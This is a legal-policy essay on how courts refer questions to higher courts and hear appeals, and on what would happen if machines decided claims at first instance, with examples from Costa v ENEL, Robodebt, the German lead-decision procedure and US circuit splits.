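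Since 2012, Dutch civil judges have been able to refer a legal question to their Supreme Court, the Hoge Raad, if they need the answer to decide a case and it matters to many similar claims. Other judges can pause cases that depend on the answer. In March 2021, a local court in Roermond asked whether businesses closed by the pandemic could pay less rent. The Hoge Raad replied that December with a formula that, in broad terms, split the loss equally between landlord and tenant after allowing for government support. A machine could then have applied the formula to thousands of leases, but it would have had no authority to choose an equal split.

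Italy added a similar procedure in 2023. The question must be seriously difficult, likely to come up in numerous cases, and not yet resolved by the Corte di cassazione, the top civil court. The referring judge has to set out the different possible interpretations, which discourages presenting one reading as the only one.

| Procedure | Main test for asking | Effect of the answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
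| EU | Answer needed to decide the case | Binds national courts throughout the EU | 16.9 months on average in 2025 |
| US | No controlling precedent, and answer may decide the case | Settles state law for the federal court | Usually no deadline |
| France | New, seriously difficult, in many disputes | Advisory | Three months |
| Netherlands | Needed, and important to many similar claims | Referring judge must follow it | About nine months in the rent case |
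| Italy | Unresolved, seriously difficult, likely to recur | Binds in that case | 90 days to accept or reject the question |

### *Costa v ENEL*

In 1962 Italy nationalised its electricity industry and created a state company, ENEL. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who owned shares in one of the nationalised companies, refused to pay an electricity bill of 1,925 lire, which converts to about one euro. He argued that the nationalisation breached the 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor.

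The dispute came before a *giudice conciliatore*, a lay magistrate who heard the smallest claims and who referred it to the Court of Justice in January 1964. Two months later, ruling on an earlier referral in Costa's dispute with ENEL, Italy's Constitutional Court held that the nationalisation law prevailed over the treaty. Italy had given the treaty effect through an ordinary statute, and a later statute overrides an earlier one. The Italian government told the Court of Justice that the magistrate's referral was inadmissible, because an Italian judge had to apply the Italian statute whatever the treaty meant.

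The Court of Justice disagreed, holding in July 1964 that member states had permanently limited their sovereign rights by creating the Community, and that national law could not override the treaty, even when parliament had passed the law after the treaty. This principle, the primacy of EU law, is now a foundation of the European legal order. The ruling helped Costa little, since the Court found that two of the four treaty articles at issue gave individuals no enforceable rights, and it left the magistrate to apply the other two.

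A machine using either method from the previous section would probably not have referred the case. A detector that compared facts would have classed it as an unpaid bill. A model trained on Italian decisions would have predicted with high confidence that the later statute prevailed, and after March 1964 it would have had a Constitutional Court judgment on that exact question.

A fixed duty to refer would have done better. Because the claim was too small to appeal, the Court of Justice treated the lay magistrate as a court of last instance, which had to refer. Costa had relied on specific treaty articles that the Court had not yet interpreted. But even this duty has an exception for irrelevant questions, and under Italian law the treaty looked irrelevant for the reason the government gave. The machine would have referred the case only if its instructions prevented it from using national precedent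 to dismiss a treaty argument as irrelevant. Those instructions would also have made it refer many hopeless arguments from people trying to avoid paying their electricity bills.

### Judges who want a different answer

The referral procedures are meant for judges who are unsure of the law, but some referring judges already have a view and want the higher court to adopt it. In a Romanian case that Lenaerts describes, the constitutional court had barred ordinary courts from checking certain legislation against EU law. An appeal court in Craiova asked the Court of Justice whether it had to obey that ruling. The Court of Justice replied that national judges must be free to make that check.

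National courts can also ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to reconsider a ruling. In *Taricco* (2015), the Court of Justice told Italian judges to ignore time limits that stopped them from punishing serious VAT fraud. Italy's Constitutional Court referred the question again, objecting that people could be punished more severely than the law had allowed when they acted. In 2017 the Court of Justice accepted an exception. Lenaerts presents such exchanges as the proper way for a national court to express disagreement.

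Under the *CILFIT* exceptions, the Italian judges might have had no duty to ask, because the Court had already interpreted the provision, but they used their right to ask. A machine that referred questions only when it had a duty to might not have sent the second *Taricco* reference. It also would not have referred the question in *Katz*, because *Goldman* had already answered it. Someone has to be able to refer a question that already has a clear answer, because that answer may no longer be right.

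### Too few references

French courts sent 17 references to the Court of Justice in 2025, compared with 110 from Italy and 63 from Poland, according to Gaudissart's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. The gap doesn't prove that French judges are withholding questions. Many of the Italian references came from a wave of asylum cases, more than half of the Polish ones concerned consumer protection, and nobody knows how many questions the French courts should have sent. But in 2018 the Court of Justice found that France had broken EU law because its highest administrative court had failed to refer a question.

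A busy court has an obvious reason not to refer questions. In *KUBERA* (2024), the Court of Justice found that Slovenia's Supreme Court had been refusing permission to appeal without considering whether it had to refer a question. In *Remling* (March 2026), the Dutch Council of State asked whether it could decide cases with brief standard reasoning. The Court held that judges who decline to refer must give specific and concrete reasons, even if no party asked for a reference. According to the European Database of Asylum Law's *CJEU* (2026), they cannot simply state that the conditions for summary reasoning are met.

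This duty would suit a machine, because a language model can write specific reasons for every case at almost no cost. But it can also write convincing reasons for a bad refusal, so humans would have to check a sample. The duty is also limited because individuals still have no right to obtain a reference, as Hilpold notes in a commentary on *Remling*.

Threatening judges with penalties can make them refer too many questions. In *Centro Petroli Roma*, described in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026), Italian judges thought national law complied with EU law but referred the question anyway because they feared personal liability if they refused. The Court replied that a reasoned refusal should not by itself expose judges to liability. A vendor fined for every question its system failed to refer would probably set the system to refer almost everything.

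### Framing the question and finding the facts

A higher court can sometimes answer a badly framed question. In *Costa*, the Milan magistrate's order mixed the meaning of the treaty with the validity of an Italian statute. The Court of Justice could not judge the statute's validity, so it picked out the questions it could answer. In *Mckesson*, the Fifth Circuit told the Louisiana court that it did not have to keep to the form of the questions in its reply.

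The more serious risk is that a well-written question will assume the old law. In *Beavis*, a machine that followed the 1915 test might have asked whether £85 was a genuine estimate of ParkingEye's loss. The correct answer was no, and it would have settled the case without anyone reconsidering the test. A machine could be told to ask every time whether the test should change, but the higher court would soon learn to skip that question.

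Referral also means that one court answers the legal question while another hears the evidence. When the US Supreme Court endorsed certification in 1960, Justice Black dissented, warning that state courts would be deciding cases "piecemeal" without complete records. The Louisiana court in *Mckesson* had to rely on the allegations in the officer's complaint, which nobody had yet proved. State courts sometimes refuse questions that lack factual context, according to Koehn Breland.

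Machines might improve on referrals by judges. A judge refers one case, but a system with 5,000 similar claims could send the higher court a summary of all of them, showing how much people were charged, how many objected and how often they had a lawyer. The court would have a much better idea of how a rule would work in practice. It would still need a real dispute between well-prepared opponents, but neither party in an £85 claim is likely to pay for argument in a supreme court.

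### Delay and volume

Automated claims arrive in bulk, so a pause of 16.9 months that may be tolerable in one case could create a large backlog. The Parking Prankster estimates that one company brings up to 2,000 claims a week. At that rate, about 147,000 parking claims could pile up while the Court of Justice considered one question, or about 95,000 at the General Court's 10.9 months. The alternatives to pausing are to keep applying the old rule and reopen the cases later, or to collect the money provisionally. Either could leave many people paying sums they did not owe, and some would never hear about the refund.

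Higher courts also have limited capacity. The 5,150 flags a year in the previous section's example are about eight times the total number of references that EU courts made in 2025. Human judges would have to combine duplicates and discard false alarms before anything reached the top court. This screening would add to the delay, and the judges could discard a good question.

### Whether a machine can be a referring court

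Only a "court or tribunal" can use Article 267. Lenaerts lists the factors the Court of Justice considers: whether the body is established by law, is permanent, has compulsory jurisdiction, hears both sides, applies rules of law, and is independent. The body need not belong to the ordinary judiciary. For example, the Court has accepted a reference from a Romanian council that resolves public procurement disputes.

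A statute could give an automated tribunal most of these features, but independence would be difficult to secure. Judges must be free from outside pressure and have no interest in the result. The usual protections concern appointment, discipline and removal, but software has no job to protect. A ministry or vendor could change its decisions through an update, which may be easier than putting pressure on a judge. Gentile's *AI in the courtroom and judicial independence* raises the broader question of whether AI in courts is compatible with the independence that EU law requires. Private arbitration is a simpler case. In *Nordsee* (1982), the Court held that an arbitrator whom the parties had chosen by contract could not make a reference, and an AI arbitrator presumably could not make one either.

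The safest solution is to make the machine part of an ordinary court and have one of that court's judges sign the reference. The judge would need the power to refuse or rewrite it. For questions of purely national law, a legislature could avoid the problem by authorising its supreme court to accept questions directly from a machine.

### Drafting a machine's duty to refer

Existing procedures supply most of the wording for such a duty. One version might read:

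1. The system shall pause a case and notify a referral judge if a party raises a point of law that could change the result and no higher court has settled it.
2. It shall do the same if human judges have given conflicting answers, or if the same objection has appeared in more than a set number of cases.
3. Whenever it decides a case despite a legal objection, it shall state whether the point is irrelevant, settled or obvious, and why. Judges shall review a random sample of these statements.
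4. Any party may ask the referral judge to send a question, including one that precedent has already answered.
5. Each request shall contain the facts, the best argument for each possible answer, and a summary of similar pending cases. The parties may comment before it goes.
6. The higher court shall accept or refuse the question within three months and give reasons for a refusal.

The number set in the second clause would need adjusting to allow for template objections. Koehn Breland's proposals for American certification are similar to the last clause. They include a deadline, compulsory reasons and something close to a presumption that state courts will answer suitable questions.

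Only the fourth clause would help a defendant like Katz. The system would correctly report that *Goldman* had settled the point, so a random check would find no error. Katz's lawyer could still ask the referral judge to send the question, but the judge would have to believe that a clear precedent was worth reconsidering, whereas the real Katz could take the question to the Supreme Court himself.

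## Human-only appeal courts and the cases that reach them

In the most popular design for keeping legal change under human control, machines decide cases at first instance and human judges staff every higher court. The design relies on appeals like the one Katz brought. The American legal columnist David Lat suggested a small version of it while waiting to contest a traffic ticket. The parties would agree to an AI judge, and either could appeal to a human one.

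Under this design, the courts that make precedent would keep working as they do now. But appeal judges can rule only on cases that losing parties bring them, so the design preserves legal development only if those parties appeal the right cases.

### How many people appeal

Appeal rates vary widely. The law professor Theodore Eisenberg studied US federal civil cases that ended between 1988 and 2000 and found appeals in 10.9% of all cases and 39.6% of those that went to trial. In state courts in 46 large counties, the Bureau of Justice Statistics counted appeals after about 15% of the civil trials that ended in 2001.

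Appeal rates for small claims are harder to find, partly because the rules often restrict appeals. A claimant who loses in a California small claims court cannot appeal. A losing defendant who appeals gets a new hearing before another judge, whose decision is normally final, so these disputes hardly ever produce a precedent. In England and Wales, drivers can challenge a council's parking penalty before independent adjudicators who work mostly online, but they challenge fewer than 1% of penalties this way.

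The closest comparison to machine judging is probably Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised welfare debts automatically. Only 1.1% of its debts received a formal internal review, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020). The figure understates how many people objected, because some who asked for a review got an informal reassessment instead. The method behind these debts was unlawful, so the low rate of review does not show that most of the decisions were right, as it might in other schemes.

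### Appeals as error correction

The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1995 why a legal system might rely on losing parties to find its mistakes. Suppose £1,000 is at stake, and an appeal court reverses 80% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones. An appeal is worth £800 on average to someone who suffered an error and £100 to someone who did not. If appealing costs £300, only people with wrong decisions will appeal. The state corrects errors without rechecking every case, and it can adjust the cost of appealing with fees or subsidies.

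For an £85 parking charge, the same appeal would be worth £68 or £8.50, so nobody would pay £300 to bring it. People who lose also have to know whether the decision was wrong, which is a lot to expect of them without a lawyer.

Shavell's model deals with errors in applying existing law, and the trial judge in *Katz* made no such error. Someone who wants the rule changed has to appeal a decision that applied it correctly, and a system that charges for appeals to discourage hopeless ones will discourage that person too.

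### Which disputes people fight

In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein asked why some disputes go to trial while most settle. Let P₁ be the claimant's estimate of the claimant's chance of winning, and P₂ the defendant's estimate of the same thing. J is the sum in dispute, and C is how much more a trial would cost the two sides together than a settlement. They go to trial only if

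P₁ − P₂ > C / J.

With £10,000 in dispute and £3,000 in extra costs, the claimant and defendant fight only if their estimates of the claimant's chance of winning differ by more than 30 percentage points. They fight if the claimant puts that chance at 70% and the defendant puts it at 30%, but settle and save the costs if both put it at 90%.

The basic model assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake and that their estimates are unbiased, with independent errors of similar size. Clear cases then settle, and most cases left for trial are close. As the estimates become more accurate, fewer cases go to trial, and claimants' win rate at trial approaches 50%, whatever the law is.

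Eisenberg found in 1990 that success rates in many kinds of federal case were far from the predicted 50%, and Shavell showed in 1996 that any rate is possible if one side has private information. Yoon-Ho Alex Lee and Daniel Klerman proved in 2016 that the 50% limit follows from the model under fairly general conditions, but real courts may be far from that limit. The more modest claim, that the cases courts decide are an unrepresentative sample of all disputes, is much better supported.

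The same reasoning applies to appeals, and it partly supports having only humans decide them. Parties disagree most about the likely outcome when the law is unclear, so the appeals that don't settle should include a disproportionate share of open legal questions.

Two kinds of case will still not reach the appeal courts. If £85 is in dispute and an appeal adds £100 in costs, C / J is more than 1, and the two sides' estimates of the chance of winning can't differ by that much. And if a rule is clear but outdated, both sides expect the court to apply it, so they don't disagree about the outcome.

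The assumption of equal stakes is also wrong for many routine claims. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", such as insurers and government agencies, which have many similar cases. A one-shotter mostly wants the money, while a repeat player also cares about the rule that will govern its other cases. It can therefore settle cases likely to set a precedent against it and fight those likely to set a favourable one. Galanter called his essay speculation, but the incentive is clear enough. Over time, precedents will tend to favour the repeat player even if every judge is impartial.

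### From 100,000 decisions to five

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine decides 100,000 claims a year and 1,000 of them raise an open legal question. If the losers appeal in 2% of cases, 20 of those 1,000 go to the appeal court. If the parties then settle three in four of those appeals, the judges decide five of the 1,000 cases.

| Assumption | Appeals with an open question | Left after settlement |
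|---|---|---|
| 2% appeal, three in four settle | 20 | 5 |
| 10% appeal when the question is open | 100 | 25 |
| 2% appeal, 19 in 20 settle | 20 | 1 |

Whether five is enough depends on how the cases are divided among legal questions. If all 1,000 cases raise the same question, as the parking claims did, one appeal can settle it. If they raise 50 questions, with 20 cases apiece, each question has about a one in ten chance of being decided on appeal in a year. A decision would take roughly a decade on average, and the machine would meanwhile answer the question about 200 times.

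Even when every case raises the same legal question, a repeat player can keep it from the judges by settling the cases that are appealed. If a parking company brings 1,000 claims a year worth £85 each and 20 are appealed, giving up those 20 costs it £1,700, plus whatever it pays towards the other side's expenses. Losing the point would put £85,000 a year at risk. A company that expected to lose would therefore have a strong reason to settle, and the other 980 motorists would never hear about it.

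### Robodebt

In Australia, the amount of many welfare payments depends on what the recipient earns each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the federal government compared the earnings people had reported with their tax records. Its system spread the income in those records evenly over the fortnights of a job. If the average was higher than the reported figure and the person could not explain why, the system treated the average as correct and raised a debt against them.

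This was a poor assumption for students and casual workers, whose income varies. Before the scheme, a human officer examined the most suspicious files and could ask an employer for the actual figures. Under the scheme, recipients had to find old payslips to disprove the debt, and the number of potential debts rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. The federal judge Murphy (2021) wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

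People could appeal a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members were human. Its first tier heard welfare cases in private, usually with only the claimant present, and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a second review, which normally led to a published decision.

In March 2017 a first-tier member, the law professor Terry Carney, ordered the department to answer specific questions of law. Kyrou (2024) recounts in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the department declined to attend the hearing. Its written reply skipped two of the questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaged tax data could not prove a debt and that the method was unlawful. In-house government lawyers had given much the same warning in December 2014, before the scheme began.

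The department decided it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, but did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. Carney ruled the same way four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In September 2017 he learned that the government would not renew his appointment. A royal commission, the highest form of public inquiry in Australia, later found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

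Between 2016 and 2022, Carney and other first-tier members questioned averaging in 431 decisions, while members accepted it in about 114. The royal commission found that the members who accepted it had not considered the relevant law as Carney had. But the department treated the disagreement among members as permission to keep averaging.

When claimants won, only the department had a reason to seek a second review, and it never did. In May 2018 it received internal advice against one challenge, with a warning that the challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Second-tier decisions were public, and a further appeal could have taken the question to a court whose ruling would have bound the department.

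Some officials did not know what the tribunal had decided. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the appeals branch told the royal commission that 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. A language model could now read and sort them in a day, which would remove that excuse. But other officials did know. After Carney published an article in 2018, the department asked an outside law firm for advice. In a draft that August, the firm advised that averaging was impermissible, and the department never had the draft finalised.

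The scheme ended only after a lawsuit, and the government nearly avoided a ruling in court too. In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, sued in the Federal Court on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, who had supposedly been overpaid $3,725. Within a week, the agency cut her debt to $603. It recalculated again, found that she owed nothing, and argued that the court had nothing left to decide.

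Her lawyers responded by filing a second case, for Deanna Amato, who had learned of her debt when the agency took her tax refund. The agency checked her payslips and found an overpayment of $1.48. This time the case continued toward a hearing. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone, and days later it conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful (Victoria Legal Aid, *Explainer*, 2019). The court made its declaration by consent, so a judge had still not decided the point after a contested hearing.

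The government later refunded the money and paid $112 million to settle a class action. The royal commission then uncovered thousands of documents about what officials had known, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

Robodebt had human reviewers, and many of them reached the right answer. But their decisions were secret and did not bind other cases, and the party that kept losing controlled whether a higher body would hear the question. Carney thought the legal issue was simple. A subtler question that most reviewers got wrong would have been even less likely to reach a court.

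### The new Australian tribunal

Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024, under a law that Kyrou described while president of the old tribunal. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. Its president must inform ministers of systemic problems and can send an important case to a senior panel. Other non-judicial members must consider the panel's decisions in similar cases, but the decisions are not binding precedents. The new tribunal can also compel an agency to take part in a hearing.

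Kyrou thought these powers would probably have exposed Robodebt by March 2017. He conceded that the department could still have avoided a panel decision by settling the case on terms that suited the claimant, but said the president could have alerted ministers and a separate review council at the same time.

That seems plausible, though publicity does not oblige an agency to change its position. In August 2024, shortly before the changeover, the old tribunal cast doubt on another method of calculating welfare debts. That October, the department announced that it would follow its own interpretation of the law instead, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also found that agencies learned particularly little from cases that settled without a decision.

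### Ruling after the parties settle

Germany has dealt with strategic settlement more directly. Since October 2024, its Federal Court of Justice, the top court for civil cases, has been able to turn an appeal into a "lead-decision procedure" if the appeal raises legal questions that matter to many other cases. The court announces the questions it intends to answer, and it answers them even if the parties then settle or withdraw the appeal. The lead decision does not affect the parties or formally bind lower courts, but it shows how the top court reads the law. Lower courts can pause similar cases while they wait for the decision.

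The court first used the procedure on 31 October 2024, in a case about data taken from Facebook. Unknown people had entered random phone numbers into Facebook's contact-import tool and collected details from the matching profiles. Tens of thousands of users sued Facebook's owner, Meta, according to heise online's *Facebook*. Before the top court had ruled on any of these claims, Meta had won more than 6,000 judgments dismissing them in full, over 85% of the total, according to *Data Litigation Update* (2024) by Freshfields, the law firm defending Meta.

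On 18 November 2024, the court held that losing control of personal data can be enough for compensation, and suggested about €100, as Taylor Wessing (2024) reports. A program trained on the earlier judgments would have learned to dismiss these claims.

The court ended up not needing the new power in this case. *Das Leitentscheidungsverfahren* (2025), an editorial in a German law journal, points out that the parties did not settle, so the court answered its questions in an ordinary judgment. Designating the case may have made settlement less attractive, since Meta could no longer prevent a ruling by paying one claimant, but a single case can't show whether it did.

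The procedure is also limited to appeals already before the top court, so a company can still settle in the courts below. In the invented example, 15 of the 20 appeals with an open question might be settled before the top court could designate one. If machines decide cases at first instance, it would make sense to give the same power to the first human court, provided it could also pay a lawyer to argue for the absent party.

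### Cases without a willing appellant

Some older procedures need no appellant. In France and the Netherlands, a senior legal officer attached to the top court can challenge a final judgment "in the interest of the law". The court can then correct the law for future cases, but its ruling does not change the outcome of the original case. In 2019, for example, a court in The Hague acquitted a doctor who had ended the life of a patient with advanced dementia on the basis of the patient's earlier written request. The prosecutors did not appeal, but the procurator general took the case to the Hoge Raad, the Dutch top court. In 2020 it left the acquittal in place and held that doctors may act on such requests under strict conditions.

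England has a similar power for criminal trials. After a jury acquits someone, the Attorney General can ask the Court of Appeal to rule on a point of law. In 2022, a Bristol jury acquitted four people prosecuted for toppling a statue of the slave trader Edward Colston. The Attorney General referred the legal question to the Court of Appeal. Later that year, the court left the acquittals in place but held that the right to protest does not protect people who cause significant damage to property.

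These powers would suit machine decisions because people could keep their quick results while a court reconsidered the rule. But an official has to find the case and want to bring it. The Attorney General belongs to the government, which would have been a serious problem in a dispute like Robodebt. The independent Dutch procurator general would be a better model. Either official would need access to the machine's decisions and the legal objections people had raised.

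Funding litigants can also produce test cases. The Australian Taxation Office has long paid some taxpayers' legal costs in disputes that would clarify uncertain law for many others, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman suggested similar programmes for other agencies. An agency that funds its own opponents can still avoid the questions it least wants a court to decide, so an independent body should choose the cases. Legal aid provided that independence in Masterton and Amato. Having more than one client also helped, because the government could cancel one debt but not every debt that might become the next test case.

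Random review takes the choice of cases away from the parties. If human judges reheard a random 1% of the 100,000 decisions in the example, they would see 1,000 cases, including about ten with an open question. That is twice as many as the appeals produced, and a repeat player could not know in advance which cases to settle. But random review is expensive, because the other 990 hearings would mostly confirm ordinary decisions. Shavell's argument for relying on appeals is that losing parties sort the cases more cheaply. Random review does, however, include people who would never appeal, and a court could reduce the cost by sampling mainly from cases in which someone had raised a legal objection.

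### Reviewing a machine's decision

Appeal courts usually work from the record of the trial, which includes the evidence, the objections and the judge's reasons. A machine that decides an £85 claim from two uploaded forms leaves little record. If nobody asked the motorist what the signs looked like, an appeal judge cannot tell whether the case is a good one for changing the law on signs. The judge could hear the evidence again, but each appeal would then cost as much as a trial. It would be better for the machine to ask follow-up questions and keep the answers, including any legal argument it rejected.

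It is also unclear how much an appeal court should defer to a machine. Appeal courts rarely disturb a trial judge's findings of fact, partly because the judge saw the witnesses. A machine that read only documents has no such advantage, because the appeal judge can read them too. But some deference would be sensible if tests showed that the machine found facts more accurately than judges do.

Questions that mix fact and law are harder. If appeal judges defer to a machine on what counts as a "reasonable time" for a delivery, and the machine routinely allows 14 days, then 14 days becomes the rule. Reviewing such questions afresh would take more of the judges' time, but would leave people to choose the rule.

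Evidence of a machine's accuracy may depend on appeals. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, proposes comparing machines with human trial judges by how well each matches the decisions of human judges on appeal. This measure is practical, but it covers only the disputes that people appealed and did not settle. A machine can also score well by predicting what appeal judges currently think, so the measure is a better test of whether a machine can apply the law than of whether it can notice that the law should change.

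### Giving up the right to appeal

An appeal court will see even fewer cases if people sign away their right to appeal. Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, imagines a state offering disability claimants an extra $20 a month. In return, a program would scan their social media for signs that they could work, and could end their benefits with no appeal. US courts have held that a government can't create a benefit and define it so that people have no right to a fair procedure for removing it. Pasquale worries that a separate bargain might take away that right, and argues that courts should refuse to enforce such a bargain because poor people should not have to trade basic rights for small sums.

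A libertarian would reply that adults can judge for themselves whether $20 is worth it, which is a stronger argument for Lat's traffic ticket than for somebody's only income. But anyone who waives an appeal also gives up a chance to correct the rule for everyone else, and has no reason to count that loss when deciding whether to sign. This would be a reason to limit waivers even between wealthy companies.

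Private arbitration already limits appeals on points of law. In the United States, courts cannot normally overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. English law allows some appeals on points of law, but the parties can exclude them in advance, and the rules of major arbitration bodies do so. An AI arbitrator could therefore decide thousands of disputes under an outdated rule without any court having the chance to revise it. A legislature could allow people to waive appeals about the facts while keeping appeals on legal questions that affect others.

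### When appeals become cheap

AI may soon produce too many appeals rather than too few. Arbel, in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, expects a litigation boom as chatbots make legal documents cheap and help people recognise that they have a claim. He cites an estimate that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved every year. Arbel argues that courts under pressure tend to adjust "legal thermostats" by demanding more evidence, raising procedural barriers or narrowing the rights themselves. More people might therefore be able to afford an appeal, but courts might make appeals harder to win.

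English judges are already dealing with AI-written filings. Rose (2026) reports in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* that one person without a lawyer recently submitted a 300-page outline argument. Sir Colin Birss, speaking shortly before he was due to become head of civil justice in England and Wales, proposed a limit of perhaps five pages for explaining a case. He also said that AI often helps people without lawyers make more relevant points than they would alone. A page limit should do little harm to how the law develops, because Beavis could have explained the penalty argument in a paragraph.

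Cheaper appeals would help with the small claims that are now missing, because in the Priest–Klein formula lower costs reduce the disagreement needed to make an £85 dispute worth fighting. But they would also weaken the sorting that Shavell relied on, in which people appeal mainly when the decision was wrong. If a chatbot can prepare an appeal for £5, even someone whose decision was right can gain by appealing, because a 10% chance of recovering £85 is worth £8.50. A £20 fee, refunded to those who win, would make that appeal unprofitable but leave it worthwhile for someone with an 80% chance. The fee would also deter a motorist with a new argument and a 10% chance of success, so the court should waive it for legal points that no higher court has settled.

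If the appeal rate in the invented example rose from 2% to 20%, the judges would have 50 cases with an open question instead of five, but they would also have 5,000 appeals to decide instead of 500. Arbel wants courts to use AI themselves to handle the volume, and a good first use would be grouping appeals based on the same argument. If a program also screened out appeals, it could miss the same legal question every time, as a novelty detector can, so judges would have to read a random sample of the appeals it rejected.

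## What higher courts learn from disagreement below

Appeal judges also learn from decisions that nobody asks them to review. When lower courts give different answers to the same legal question, the judges above them can see that the question is unsettled, compare the reasons on each side, and sometimes find out how each answer works in practice. If a single machine decided every claim at first instance, it would give one answer everywhere, and most of this evidence would disappear even if humans still staffed every appeal court.

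### Circuit splits

The US federal courts have the best-studied version of this process. Thirteen courts of appeals sit below the Supreme Court, and twelve of them each cover a region called a circuit. Until the Supreme Court rules on a question of federal law, each court of appeals can answer it independently, and the trial courts below that court must follow its answer. A disagreement between two of these courts is called a circuit split. Lawyers say a question "percolates" while several lower courts consider it before the highest court settles it.

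The dispute over the disability grid percolated in this way before *Heckler v. Campbell*, so the justices had eight courts' answers to compare.

The Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases. Its Rule 10, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), limits review to "compelling reasons", such as a conflict between courts of appeals on an important matter, a conflict between a court of appeals and a state's highest court, or an important federal question that the Supreme Court has not settled but should. In the term that began in October 2024, litigants filed 3,856 cases and the Court decided 68 after argument. Apparent conflicts often make up around 70% of the cases it hears.

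Lawyers know that a conflict between lower courts makes the Supreme Court more likely to hear a case, and they tend to exaggerate such conflicts. *Resolving Circuit Splits* (2026) cites a study of petitions from 1986 to 1993 in which more than half alleged a conflict. The Court's law clerks thought only 14% of those conflicts were genuine, and the Court agreed to hear about 16% of the genuine ones.

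In *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to apply to the federal government a rule that would have cut percolation short. Under that rule, a private company that loses an issue to one opponent often cannot reopen it against the next. Sergio Mendoza, a Filipino veteran of the Second World War, applied for US citizenship under a wartime statute that had expired. He argued that the government had unfairly deprived him of the chance to apply in time. A federal trial court had already accepted this argument from other Filipino veterans, and the lower courts in Mendoza's case held that the government could not contest it again.

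The justices decided that this rule should not bind the federal government, partly because the government litigates all over the country and on unusually important questions. They also worried about "freezing the first final decision rendered on a particular legal issue", which would keep the Court from seeing several courts of appeals explore the issue. A national system of automated adjudication could have the same effect. Once the first appeal court had ruled, the operator would probably update the software everywhere, and no other court would have a reason to look at the question afresh.

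But disagreement also means that people in the same position get different results depending on where they live. In a 1983 death penalty case, *Gilliard v. Mississippi*, Justice Marshall objected that prisoners could be dead before the Court had the other courts' views it was waiting for. An agency can also exploit disagreement, as the Australian welfare department did when it treated conflicting tribunal decisions as permission to keep averaging incomes. Justice Brandeis wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important to settle a rule than to settle it right, and on that view a machine's uniformity is a large benefit.

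### When to stop waiting

The political scientists Clark and Kastellec (2013), in *The Supreme Court and Percolation in the Lower Courts*, treat the Supreme Court's choice between waiting and ruling as an optimal stopping problem, a problem of deciding when to stop gathering information and act. In their model, lower courts answer a new legal question one at a time, each choosing rule A or rule B. After each decision, the Supreme Court either sets a national rule or waits for another court to decide. Each time it waits, it loses k because the question stays open, plus c if the lower courts are in conflict. It loses L if it chooses the wrong rule. The "right" rule is the one the justices would choose if they had no uncertainty.

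Let v be the justices' estimate of the probability that A is right, and λ the chance that a lower court picks the wrong rule. If the next court chooses A, the estimate rises to

v(1 − λ) / [v(1 − λ) + (1 − v)λ].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 30%, the justices start out thinking rules A and B equally likely to be right, a wrong rule does 100 units of harm, and each wait during a conflict does 5. If the first court chooses A and the second chooses B, the justices are back at 50%, and ruling now has an expected harm of 50. One more decision would make them 70% sure of one rule or the other and reduce the expected harm to 30, so waiting is better even though it adds 5. But if five courts choose A before a sixth chooses B, the justices are still 97% sure of A. Ruling now then has an expected harm of about 3, which is less than the 5 from waiting.

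A higher court therefore has reason to wait when a conflict arises early and to step in when it arises late. Clark and Kastellec checked this against 336 conflicts that the Supreme Court resolved between 1985 and 1995. The Court took the case immediately 46% of the time when the second court to rule created the conflict, and 71% of the time when the seventh did. On average, 4.5 courts had ruled before the Supreme Court heard the question. The sample contains only conflicts that the Court eventually resolved, so it cannot show how often the justices waited and never resolved the conflict.

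In the model, waiting is most valuable when lower courts are moderately reliable. If they are hardly ever wrong, the justices learn nearly everything from one decision, so a sufficiently accurate machine would make percolation unnecessary. But it is hard to know whether a machine is accurate on a question nobody has answered before. A test on past cases doesn't measure this, and with only one machine there is no second answer to compare.

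Justices also learn more from a decision that goes against a lower court's known leanings than from one that follows them, because the case for it must have been strong enough to overcome those leanings. A machine's decisions could carry the same information only if people knew which way it leaned.

Deborah Beim's *Learning in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2017) models which case a top court should review. In the model, an unbiased lower-court judge reaches an extreme decision only when one side's evidence is much stronger than the other's. The justices can therefore infer something about the evidence from decisions they don't review, and spend their limited time on the case they will learn most from. They can do this because lower-court judges adjust the rule itself in response to what the parties show them. A machine told to apply one fixed rule would not adjust it, so the justices could infer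 little from its decisions about whether the evidence supported a different rule.

### Doubts about percolation

Many judges and scholars assume that percolation improves the law. The law professors Coenen and Davis (2021), in *Percolation's Value*, think its benefits usually fall short of its costs. They consider five kinds of information that a top court might get from several lower-court decisions:

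- ideas and arguments;
- a wider range of facts, so that one odd case doesn't distort the rule;
- evidence of how each rule works in practice;
- a preview of how the public or other lawyers will react; and
- signals about the answer, such as near-unanimity among the lower courts.

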